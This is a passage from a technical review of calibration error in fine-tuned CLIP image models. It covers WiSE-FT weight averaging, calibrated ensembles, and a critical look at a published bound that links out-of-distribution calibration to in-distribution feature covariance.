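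Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison, without Lipsum-FT, on a smaller convolutional CLIP and on the larger ViT-L/14. For ViT-L/14, the results labeled FT in the summary table are labeled LP-FT in the detailed table, and vice versa, so the ranking of these two methods is unknown.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
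| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 59.83% | 0.0624 | 42.52% | 0.0955 |
| ResNet-50 | FT | 76.21% | 0.0983 | 41.97% | 0.2804 |
| ResNet-50 | LP-FT | 76.25% | 0.1042 | 41.62% | 0.3274 |
| ResNet-50 | FLYP | 76.16% | 0.0516 | 42.70% | 0.2127 |
| ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 75.55% | 0.0590 | 70.93% | 0.0711 |
| ViT-L/14 | FT in the summary, LP-FT in the detail | 85.26% | 0.0993 | 65.98% | 0.2036 |
| ViT-L/14 | LP-FT in the summary, FT in the detail | 84.74% | 0.1056 | 64.11% | 0.2521 |
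| ViT-L/14 | FLYP | 86.19% | 0.0729 | 71.44% | 0.1470 |

Fine-tuning raises ECE under distribution shift on every model, including the larger ones. For ViT-L/14 under shift, one of FT and LP-FT lowers accuracy by about five points and multiplies ECE by 2.9, while the other lowers accuracy by about seven points and multiplies ECE by 3.5.

On ResNet-50, LP-FT loses its advantage over FT and has higher calibration error on ImageNet and every shifted set. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A is 18.6% and its ECE is 0.518, which implies a mean confidence of about 70% if it is overconfident throughout. FLYP is better calibrated than both FT and LP-FT on ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, but worse than LP-FT on ViT-B/16. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation* found that LP-FT can have good accuracy but worse OOD calibration than plain fine-tuning, which fits the results on one of these backbones and contradicts those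 on another.

### How firm the ranking is

Oh and colleagues give no error bars for these results. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of ECE over five measurements was at most 0.004 on any ImageNet test set. If repeated runs vary as little in Oh and colleagues' set-up, chance cannot explain a gap of 0.07 between FT and LP-FT. The choice of settings is a more serious worry.

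The paper by Oh and colleagues appears to contain two different LP-FT runs on ViT-B/16, since LP-FT's ImageNet-A accuracy is 49.31% in the main table but 46.29% in a table of additional comparisons. The second table lists no calibration errors, so the difference in ECE between the two runs is unknown. Part of LP-FT's advantage over FT could also come from its shorter encoder training, because ECE tends to rise as fine-tuning continues.

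Different learning rates complicate the comparison between FT and FLYP. Nam and colleagues trained FT on the same number of images as Oh and colleagues, but at a third of the learning rate. On the four test sets that both used, FT raised the average ECE by 0.088 in Nam and colleagues' experiments and by 0.132 in Oh and colleagues'. FLYP also ran at the lower rate, so some of its advantage may come from that rather than from the contrastive loss. Running FT at 1e-5 in the same code would separate the two effects.

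Lipsum-FT's first place is better supported, because two groups report it. However, the accuracies that Oh and colleagues list for it match those of Nam and colleagues to the last printed decimal on every dataset they share, which suggests that they were copied. The ECE values differ (0.038 and 0.008 on ImageNet), which could be due to different binning or a different trained model. If the model was different, the accuracy and ECE in Oh and colleagues' row would come from two models.

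### Training small parts of the backbone

Many users do not update all of CLIP's weights. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2025) compares two alternatives in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a server averages the resulting weights. Prompt tuning learns a few input vectors for the text encoder. Backbone fine-tuning, in the paper's sense, trains small additions or a few selected weights inside the encoders and leaves the rest frozen. LoRA, for example, adds a low-rank matrix to a frozen weight matrix.

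On CIFAR-100 split among 100 clients, LoRA reached 83.70% accuracy with an ECE of 0.067. The most accurate of four prompt-tuning methods reached 74.81%, and the lowest ECE among them was 0.089. Adding a calibration loss to prompt tuning helped little. When clients held images in different styles, the gap in ECE was much smaller, with 0.019 for the best backbone method and 0.023 for the best prompt method.

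Not every form of backbone fine-tuning produced good calibration. VeRA, a relative of LoRA with fewer trainable weights, had an ECE of 0.106 on CIFAR-100, worse than three of the four prompt methods. However, another table in the paper lists an ECE of 0.077 and accuracy eight points higher for what appears to be the same VeRA experiment.

Singha and colleagues attribute the advantage to how each method responds to averaging. Learned prompts move the class vectors directly, so differences between clients' prompts change the gaps between logits and therefore the confidence. Changes inside the backbone can have a weaker effect on the logits. The paper's bound on the extra calibration error is proportional to the distance between the averaged model and one trained on all the data in one place.

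That distance is zero in ordinary fine-tuning, so the explanation no longer applies. The prompt methods were much better calibrated when trained centrally. CoOp, the standard one, had an ECE of 0.019 on CIFAR-100 in central training and 0.093 in federated training. Singha and colleagues did not run the backbone methods centrally or test full fine-tuning, so their result supports backbone fine-tuning over prompt tuning only for federated CLIP.

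## WiSE-FT and the averaging of zero-shot and fine-tuned models

WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) averages the weights of zero-shot CLIP, which is better calibrated under shift, and a fine-tuned model, which is more accurate on ImageNet. This takes no further training and produces a single network that runs as fast as either original model. When Oh and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to CLIP ViT-B/16, it nearly halved the OOD ECE of FT but reduced that of LP-FT and FLYP much less.

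### The two steps

Wortsman and colleagues first fine-tune the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ on the new task, which gives the weights $\theta_1$. They then choose a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and classify with

$$\text{wse}(x,\alpha) = f\bigl(x,\,(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1\bigr).$$

The averaged model is zero-shot CLIP at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=1$. In between, each parameter is a weighted average of its zero-shot and fine-tuned values. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ to users who know nothing about the images they will apply the model to.

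Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the whole straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least the average of the two original models' accuracies, weighted by the same $\alpha$, and at some values it was higher than both. They leave the exact reason as an open problem.

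### When averaging weights equals averaging outputs

If fine-tuning changed only the classifier $W$, both models share the same image features $g(x)$, and

$$g(x)^\top\bigl[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1.$$

The logits of the averaged model are then exactly the average of the two models' logits.

This fails when the encoder changes too. Suppose, generously, that averaging the encoder's weights simply averaged its features, from $g_0$ and $g_1$ to $(1-\alpha)g_0+\alpha g_1$. Multiplying by the averaged classifier would still give

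$$(1-\alpha)\,g_0^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g_1^\top W_1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(g_1-g_0)^\top(W_1-W_0).$$

The last term is the difference between averaging the weights and averaging the outputs. If training raised one feature from 1 to 2 and its classifier weight from 1 to 2, the two models' logits are 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5. The model with averaged weights returns 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. So where training made the features and the classifier grow together, averaging the weights removes more of the resulting growth in the logit than averaging the outputs. A real encoder is also nonlinear in its weights, which adds differences this formula omits.

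Averaging the weights and averaging the outputs give the same result if the network's output changes linearly with its weights along the whole path between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues prove this and suggest that fine-tuning may come close to meeting this condition, since it resembles the late phase of training, when a linear approximation becomes more accurate. In their experiments the two averages differed, but both improved the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. Averaging outputs takes twice the computation because both networks have to run.

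### How an average changes confidence

The linear case shows how averaging can change confidence. With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin, which is the first class's logit minus the second's. In the invented examples below, the fine-tuned model has a margin of 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Zero-shot margin | Average margin | Fine-tuned confidence | Confidence, averaged logits | Confidence, averaged probabilities |
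|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (models agree) | 3 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.862 |
| −1 (models disagree) | 2 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.631 |

Confidence falls much more when the two models disagree than when they agree. But averaging the logits still gives 88% confidence in an answer that the zero-shot model does not predict, because the fine-tuned model's margin is larger. If longer training had doubled that margin to 10, the average margin in the second row would be 4.5 and the confidence 0.989. The more overconfident the fine-tuned model is, the less averaging the logits corrects it.

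With more than two classes, averaging logits can raise confidence above that of either model. Suppose one model gives three classes the logits 3, 2 and 0, and the other gives them 3, 0 and 2. Each is 71% confident in the first class, but they disagree about the runner-up. The averaged logits are 3, 1 and 1, which give a confidence of 79%. Averaging the probabilities would leave it at 71%. The highest entry of an average of two probability vectors can't exceed the average of their highest entries, so averaging probabilities never produces more confidence than the two models have on average. This limit doesn't apply to averaging logits or weights.

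### Which parent is more confident

A good average should predict like zero-shot CLIP on unusual images and like the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues tested this using a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution) on which they had fine-tuned only the linear classifier. Where the two models' predictions differed, the average matched the fine-tuned classifier more often on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and zero-shot CLIP more often on the other four shifted sets.

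"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" measured the average margin between each model's two highest logits. The fine-tuned classifier had the larger margin on ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP had the larger margin under distribution shift. The paper concluded that each model is more confident where it is more accurate, so their average can favor the more accurate model on each distribution.

This explanation is harder to apply to full fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues found that FT was far more confident than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, though almost equally accurate. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the margin between two logits is a different measure from the probability of the top class. Still, if confidence alone decided which model's prediction the average followed, it should follow the fine-tuned model too often on sketches. Yet averaging helps more after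 full fine-tuning than after training only the classifier. For ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found best average accuracies on the shifted sets of 63.5% and 61.1% respectively, compared with about 58% for zero-shot CLIP.

One possible reason is that the average depends on the models' relative confidence on the images where they disagree. A fine-tuned model may be overconfident overall but less confident than usual on the images it gets wrong, which mean margins and mean confidences can't show.

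### Measured calibration after averaging

Oh and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to their FT, LP-FT and FLYP models. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose to 62.36% for FT, 61.63% for LP-FT and 63.42% for FLYP, all above zero-shot CLIP's 58.39%. Zero-shot CLIP stayed ahead only on ImageNet-R, where it led FT and FLYP by about half a point or less. Calibration errors improved less evenly than accuracy.

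| Test set | Zero-shot | FT, averaged | LP-FT, averaged | FLYP, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0570 | 0.0714 | 0.0510 | 0.0773 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.0548 | 0.0873 | 0.0895 | 0.1087 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.0541 | 0.0744 | 0.0561 | 0.0806 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0967 | 0.1509 | 0.1917 | 0.1963 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.0850 | 0.1391 | 0.1587 | 0.1798 |
| ObjectNet | 0.0780 | 0.1528 | 0.2014 | 0.1995 |
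| Average of the five shifts | 0.0736 | 0.1209 | 0.1395 | 0.1530 |
| Same average before WiSE-FT | – | 0.2186 | 0.1468 | 0.1836 |

None of the averaged models comes near zero-shot CLIP's calibration error of 0.0736, and Lipsum-FT has a lower error than all of them (0.0914) without averaging. FT had the worst OOD calibration of the three before averaging and has the best afterwards. After averaging, FLYP has the highest accuracy but the worst calibration, so choosing among these models by accuracy would select the most miscalibrated one.

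ECE can fall because accuracy rises or because confidence drops. Computing mean confidence separates the two effects. It equals accuracy plus ECE, again assuming overconfidence in every bin.

| Method | Accuracy before and after | Implied mean confidence before and after | Fall in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 57.5% → 62.4% | 79.4% → 74.5% | 0.098 |
| LP-FT | 59.9% → 61.6% | 74.6% → 75.6% | 0.007 |
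| FLYP | 59.4% → 63.4% | 77.8% → 78.7% | 0.031 |

For FT, the two effects are about equal. For LP-FT and FLYP, the averaged model seems to be slightly more confident than the fine-tuned one, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose faster than confidence. The increase in confidence is clearest for FLYP on ImageNet-R, where the implied confidence rises from 81% to 86%, even though zero-shot CLIP's is at most 83%. The three-class example shows how an average can be more confident than both of the models it combines, but it does not prove that this happened here.

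The calculation would be wrong if averaging had made the models underconfident. In that case, FLYP's ECE of 0.1798 on ImageNet-Sketch would imply a mean confidence of about 35%. That is below zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence of at least 40%, so underconfidence is possible but less likely.

WiSE-FT reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy under shift by improving accuracy and, for FT, also by lowering confidence. However, it doesn't reliably remove overconfidence.

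### Choosing the coefficient

Wortsman and colleagues list the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 at 21 values of $\alpha$. A selection of these results shows that the most accurate mixture varies by test set.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 49.8% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% | 69.9% | 80.1% | 54.6% |
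| 0.40 | 80.5% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% | 63.0% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 52.2% |
| 0.70 | 82.6% | 60.6% | 73.2% | 75.2% | 47.4% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 36.7% |

Choosing $\alpha$ by ImageNet accuracy would give a value between 0.65 and 0.75, all of which reach 82.6%. Average accuracy under shift would then be two to four points below its maximum, which occurs at $\alpha = 0.40$. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, is also highest at 0.70, while accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A is highest at 0.30 or less.

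Choosing $\alpha$ by OOD ECE would probably give a value close to zero, because zero-shot CLIP has the lowest OOD ECE of all the models compared so far. Setting $\alpha$ to exactly zero loses the whole gain on ImageNet, but at 0.25 the model already has almost three quarters of that gain and nearly all of the gain under shift. Oh and colleagues give calibration errors for only one coefficient per method, so it is unknown how fast ECE rises between 0 and 0.25.

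They write that they chose the coefficient $\alpha$ separately for each method to minimise ECE on ImageNet, but their results don't fit this rule. Since $\alpha$ can equal or approach 0 and 1, the lowest ECE on the path can't be higher than that of the better of the two models being averaged. Zero-shot CLIP has an ID ECE of 0.0570, yet the averaged FT model has 0.0714 and the averaged FLYP model 0.0773. The averaged FLYP model is also worse than FLYP before averaging, which had 0.0635. The averaged LP-FT model exceeds this limit by only 0.0005.

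The coefficient may have been chosen from a coarse set of values, on other images or by a different criterion from the one described. Maximising ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the result either, because averaging lowered FLYP's ImageNet accuracy from 82.69% to 82.53%. FT's accuracies after averaging (81.96% on ImageNet and 62.36% under shift) are similar to those of Wortsman and colleagues for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.55, which suggests a value near the recommended default. LP-FT changed so little that its coefficient may have been close to 1. If so, the gap between FT's improvement and LP-FT's comes partly from unequal coefficients and is weak evidence of which method benefits more from averaging.

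ID ECE would be a poor guide for choosing the mixing coefficient. LP-FT is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but not under shift, so the coefficient with the lowest ID ECE could produce a model close to the fine-tuned one, with most of its overconfidence.

Averaging makes other settings less critical. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with learning rates of 3e-5 and 3e-6, the results differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as eight points under shift. Averaging removed the larger rate's disadvantage. It also brings the results of separate studies closer together. Before averaging, the FT model of Oh and colleagues was 3.7 points more accurate under shift than that of Wortsman and colleagues, but after averaging the two differ by about one point.

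An exponential moving average of the weights during training has a similar effect if it starts from $\theta_0$. After $T$ steps with decay $\beta$, the zero-shot weights make up a share $\beta^T$ of the average. After ten epochs on ImageNet, or 25,000 steps, that share is 8% for a decay of 0.9999 and practically zero for 0.999. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the decay moves the model along nearly the same accuracy curve as changing $\alpha$. An average with only a small share of the zero-shot weights is close to $\alpha=1$, which may be why the moving average that Nam and colleagues tested barely improved calibration.

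### Averaging the outputs of calibrated models

An overconfident parent dominates an average, so one could correct its confidence first. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, do this with a "standard" and a "robust" model. For CLIP on ImageNet, these are the fine-tuned and the zero-shot model. The procedure needs only ID validation images:

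1. Give each model its own temperature, chosen so that its mean confidence on the validation images equals its accuracy there.
2. Run both models on each new image and average their probabilities.

Across eleven natural distribution shifts, average OOD accuracy was 74.5% for the ensemble, 72.3% for the robust models and 65.2% for the standard models. The ensemble also had the highest average ID accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, -R and -Sketch, the three shifted ImageNet sets in the study, it was at least as accurate as the better of the two models it combined.

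The calibration step contributed to this. Over fourteen datasets, including three with artificially reversed correlations, OOD accuracy was 74.7% with calibration and 73.1% without. Choosing the ensemble weights to maximise ID accuracy gave only 72.1%, which confirms that ID accuracy is a poor way to set the mixture when averaging outputs. Wortsman and colleagues point out that their own output ensembles improved the trade-off even without calibration, which is compatible with these results because calibration can add to an existing benefit. They also temperature-scaled the zero-shot weights of ALIGN, another image-text model, before interpolating them.

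Better accuracy does not show that the ensemble is well calibrated. After calibrating the models on ID data, Kumar and colleagues measured an average ID ECE of 1.6% for the standard models and 2.3% for the robust ones. On OOD data, the averages were 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones. The standard model could still be more confident than the robust one while being less accurate. These results are for the separate models and don't measure the ensemble's calibration.

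The rule for averaging probabilities gives a rough estimate of how well calibrated the ensemble could be. Under shift, the implied mean confidence is 79.4% for Oh and colleagues' FT model and at most 65.8% for zero-shot CLIP, so an equal average of their uncorrected probabilities would have a mean confidence of at most 72.6%. If the ensemble were as accurate as WiSE-FT (62.4%), its mean confidence would exceed its accuracy by at most 10.2 points, compared with about 12.1 for WiSE-FT. Equal accuracy is an assumption, but Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging probabilities in the linear case gave about the same accuracy as averaging weights.

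There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that averaging produces calibrated confidence. Kumar and colleagues prove that if two models are calibrated, the classes are balanced and the models' outputs are independent given the true label, the best combination adds their logits. Margins of 1 and 5 would then give 6, or 99.8% confidence. If the zero-shot model added no information to the fine-tuned model's, the right margin would still be 5. Averaging gives 3, which is too low in both cases. So averaging the logits of two calibrated models would give underconfident predictions when the models agree. Averaging can help with a fine-tuned CLIP because the fine-tuned margin was already too large, and the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the images, which is another reason to expect a fixed average to be well calibrated on some test sets and not on others.

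### Other ways to average

Model soups average several fine-tuned models. If all of them were trained with cross-entropy on the same images, they probably share much of their overconfidence, and averaging does little to reduce what they share. Model Stock, a related method that needs only a few fine-tuned models, reaches 84.10% on ImageNet and an average of 62.40% on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch, according to figures that Oh and colleagues took from its original paper. FT with WiSE-FT averages 63.7% on the same four sets but scores two points lower on ImageNet. Oh and colleagues list no ECE for Model Stock because the original paper did not evaluate it.

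DaWin (2024) interpolates the weights separately for each input, without further training. This is attractive because the accuracies above show that ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R need very different values of $\alpha$, so any single value is a compromise. But a rule that gives more weight to the more confident model would have the same problem as the fixed average. On sketches, it would tend to favour the overconfident fine-tuned model unless that model's confidence were corrected first.

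## The bound that links calibration error on shifted data to in-distribution features

As LP-FT's results showed, a model can be well calibrated on ImageNet and still badly calibrated under shift. Users rarely have labelled images from the shifted domain, so it would help to know what else they could measure on ImageNet. Oh and colleagues propose the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the image features, which is near zero when some features are nearly redundant. They prove that OOD calibration error is at most the sum of four terms. One is the ID calibration error, and another grows as the smallest singular value shrinks. CaRot's training losses target these two terms.

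The inequality is true, but it can't rule out any outcome because its right side is always larger than the largest possible error. It builds on a theorem about ratios of errors that Dong and Ma (2022) proved in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, and that theorem can be informative.

### The theorem

Labels are 0 or 1. The input $x = (x[1],\dots,x[d])$ is a list of $d$ features, which for CLIP is the output of the image encoder, and the model $h(x)$ returns the probability that the label is 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ ID images, every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

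$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}})} + \Delta + \mathcal{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\log\frac1\delta + d_h\log\frac{N}{d_h}\Bigr)}\right).$$

- $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ is the average of $(h(x)-h_0(x))^2$ over domain $\mathcal{D}$, which is the mean squared distance between the model and a calibrated reference predictor $h_0$. The hat on $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$ marks an average over the $N$ images.
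- $h_0$ is the member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the smallest calibration error $\mathbb{E}[(h(x)-c(x))^2]$. Here $c(x) = \mathbb{E}[y\mid h(x)]$ is the share of positive labels among all inputs that receive the same prediction as $x$.
- $\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}}$ is the covariance matrix of the ID features after standardising each one to mean 0 and variance 1, so its entries are correlations. $\sigma_{\min}$ is its smallest singular value. For a covariance matrix, the singular values are also the eigenvalues.
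- $\Delta = \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*)$ is the joint error of $h^*$, the single predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ that does best on both domains together.
- The last term covers sampling error and shrinks as $N$ grows. The pseudo-dimension $d_h$ measures how flexible the class $\mathcal{H}$ is, and $\mathcal{O}$ hides a constant.

Oh and colleagues treat $\Delta$ and the sampling term as fixed by the problem. Training can reduce the other two terms using only ID images.

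The bound uses squared errors, whereas ECE averages absolute gaps, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.04 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.2. The sampling term is small if the features are fixed. A linear model on 512 features has a pseudo-dimension of 513, and with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images the square root is about 0.06. But fine-tuning learns the features from the same images, so 513 understates how flexible the whole model is.

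The theorem rests on four main assumptions, apart from covariate shift and a $\sigma_{\min}$ above zero:

- The labels are binary.
- The predictor is additive, which means that $h(x) = \sum_i h_i(x[i])$. Each $h_i$ can be any function of its own feature, but no function can combine two features.
- The marginals match. Each feature, taken alone, has the same distribution on ID and OOD data, and only the relations between features change.
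- Every pair of features has a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

Dong and Ma illustrate this kind of shift with a model that predicts lightning storms from rainfall and temperature. On the US west coast the rainy season falls in the cold months, while on the east coast rainfall and temperature are less closely linked. The range of temperatures is similar on both coasts, so if a model is trained on one coast and used on the other, its inputs have values like those in the training data but combine them in new ways.

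### From ID error to OOD error

The first step of the proof comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one domain and applied to another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) bounds a classifier's error on the new domain by its error on the old one, the joint error of the best single classifier, and a measure of the discrepancy between the domains. The discrepancy is how much more often a pair of classifiers can disagree on one domain than on the other. For example, if two classifiers agree on all photographs but not on sketches, we can't use labelled photographs to choose between them for sketches.

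Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Multiple Source Domain Adaptation*, gave a version for real-valued predictions and absolute error. Oh and colleagues replace the absolute error with squared error and define the discrepancy as

$$sd_{\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h,h') - \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h,h')\bigr|, \qquad \varepsilon_{\mathcal{D}}(h,h') = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[(h(x)-h'(x))^2].$$

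They then compare the model with the best joint predictor $h^*$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) &\le \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h,h^*)\\
&\le \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h,h^*) + sd_{\mathcal{H}}\\
&\le \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h^*) + sd_{\mathcal{H}}\\
&= \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + sd_{\mathcal{H}} + \Delta.
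\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use a triangle inequality, by which the distance from $h$ to $h_0$ is at most the distance from $h$ to $h^*$ plus the distance from $h^*$ to $h_0$. The second line follows from the definition of $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$. A standard result on regression then bounds the true ID error by its average over $N$ images plus the sampling term.

### Classification error and the Brier decomposition

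Oh and colleagues also derive an inequality for classification error, with the same right side:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(h(x)-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[c(x)^2] - 1 \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}})} + \Delta + \mathcal{O}(\cdot).$$

This comes from a decomposition of the Brier score, here in its form for binary labels. Oh and colleagues write it as

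$$\mathbb{E}[(h(x)-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h(x)-c(x))^2] + 1 - \mathbb{E}[c(x)^2].$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error, and $\mathbb{E}[c(x)^2]$ is the sharpness, which is large when the model sorts inputs into groups that are almost all positive or almost all negative. Moving the last two terms to the left leaves only the calibration error on the right, and the earlier bound then applies to it. This substitution relies on the assumption that the model is expressive enough to represent $c$.

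The constant 1 in the printed formula is wrong for binary labels. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for half of the images, of which 70% are positive, and 0.2 for the other half, of which 30% are positive. Its Brier score is 0.22, its calibration error 0.01 and its sharpness 0.29, but the printed formula gives 0.01 + 1 − 0.29 = 0.72. The correct constant is $\mathbb{E}[y]$, the share of positive labels, which gives 0.01 + 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.22. A constant of 1 is correct for the version of the Brier score that sums over all classes. The inequality still holds with the wrong constant, but it is weaker.

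The left side of the inequality, the sum of Brier score and sharpness, equals the calibration error plus a constant, so it does not measure accuracy. With balanced classes, a perfect classifier has a Brier score of 0 and a sharpness of 0.5, while a model that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a sharpness of 0.25. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and the sum is 0.5 for both. The inequality therefore limits classification error only if the model's sharpness on OOD data is already known.

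### Dong and Ma's theorem

The discrepancy $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$ depends on OOD images, which are not available during fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues therefore replace it with $d/\sigma_{\min}$, using the theorem by Dong and Ma.

For a training distribution $P$, a test distribution $Q$ and a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, Dong and Ma define the restricted error ratio

$$\tau(P,Q,\mathcal{F}) = \sup_{f,g\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{m_Q(f,g)}{m_P(f,g)},$$

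where $m_P(f,g)$ and $m_Q(f,g)$ are the mean squared differences between $f$ and $g$ on $P$ and on $Q$.

If $\tau$ is 10, two models whose mean squared difference on the training distribution is 0.001 can differ by at most 0.01 on the test distribution. Their theorem applies to all distributions $P$ and $Q$ over $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with matching marginals, provided that every pair $(x_i,x_j)$ has a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. $\mathcal{F}$ contains the additive functions $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$ with finite mean squares, and $\tilde\Sigma_P$ is the covariance matrix of the standardised features on $P$. Then

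$$\tau(P,Q,\mathcal{F}) \le \frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_P)},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, the same number as $\sigma_{\min}$.

The argument comes down to two inequalities. Because $\mathcal{F}$ is closed under subtraction, it is enough to study one function $f=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, and one can take each part to have mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i f_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le d\sum_i\mathbb{E}[f_i^2], \qquad \mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i f_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] \ge \lambda_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_P)\sum_i\mathbb{E}[f_i^2].$$

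The left inequality holds for any distribution, and the worst case on the test data is that all the parts $f_i$ vary together. Each part depends on one feature, and the marginals match, so the sum $\sum_i\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$ is the same on $P$ and $Q$. It therefore cancels when we divide the two inequalities, which gives the theorem.

The right-hand inequality limits how far the parts can cancel out on the training data, and it needs the Gaussian assumption. For a Gaussian pair with correlation $\rho$, any function of a feature splits into a linear component and components of higher degree. The components of degree $n$ have correlation $\rho^n$. Since $|\rho|$ is at most 1, no nonlinear function of one feature can correlate with the other feature more strongly than a linear function does, so the ordinary correlations are enough to bound the cancellation.

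Without the assumption, two features can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other. Let $x_1$ be standard Gaussian and $x_2 = (x_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$. Their correlation is zero, so $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and the theorem would limit the ratio to 2. But the additive function $(x_1^2-1)/\sqrt2 - x_2$ is zero on all training data. If the features become independent on the test data, its mean square there is 2, and the ratio is infinite.

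Some restriction on the models is also unavoidable. Dong and Ma show that if the test data extend beyond the region the training data cover, then under a mild condition some two-layer neural networks agree perfectly on the training data but differ widely on the test data. They call their assumptions "stylized".

### Two redundant features

The case of two features shows why redundancy is risky. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standardised and have correlation $\rho \ge 0$ on ID data. Then

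$$\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\\rho&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, so $\sigma_{\min} = 1-\rho$. One model uses $x_1$ and another uses $x_2$. Their difference $x_1-x_2$ has a mean square of $1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho)$ on ID data. If the correlation turns to −1 on OOD data, $x_2$ equals $-x_1$ and the mean square becomes 4. The ratio is

$$\frac{4}{2(1-\rho)} = \frac{2}{1-\rho} = \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

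so the limit proved by Dong and Ma is reached exactly.

| ID correlation | $\sigma_{\min}$ | Difference, ID | Difference, OOD correlation 0 | Difference, OOD correlation −1 | $d/\sigma_{\min}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 4 | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the two models fit the training data almost equally well, so small chance differences in training can determine which one the user gets. This is harmless while the features stay correlated, but the two models give very different answers when the correlation breaks. The worst case requires the correlation to reverse completely, but the table shows that losing the correlation is enough to produce half that effect.

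### Why the published inequality excludes nothing

The objections from here on are original analysis and don't appear in either paper, except where one of them is named.

Oh and colleagues get from a difference to a ratio by a short argument. Let $a$ be the mean squared disagreement between two models on OOD data and $b$ their disagreement on ID data. Both lie between 0 and 1 because the models return probabilities. Dividing $a$ by a number no larger than 1 can't make it smaller, so

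$$a - b \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{a}{b} \;\le\; \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

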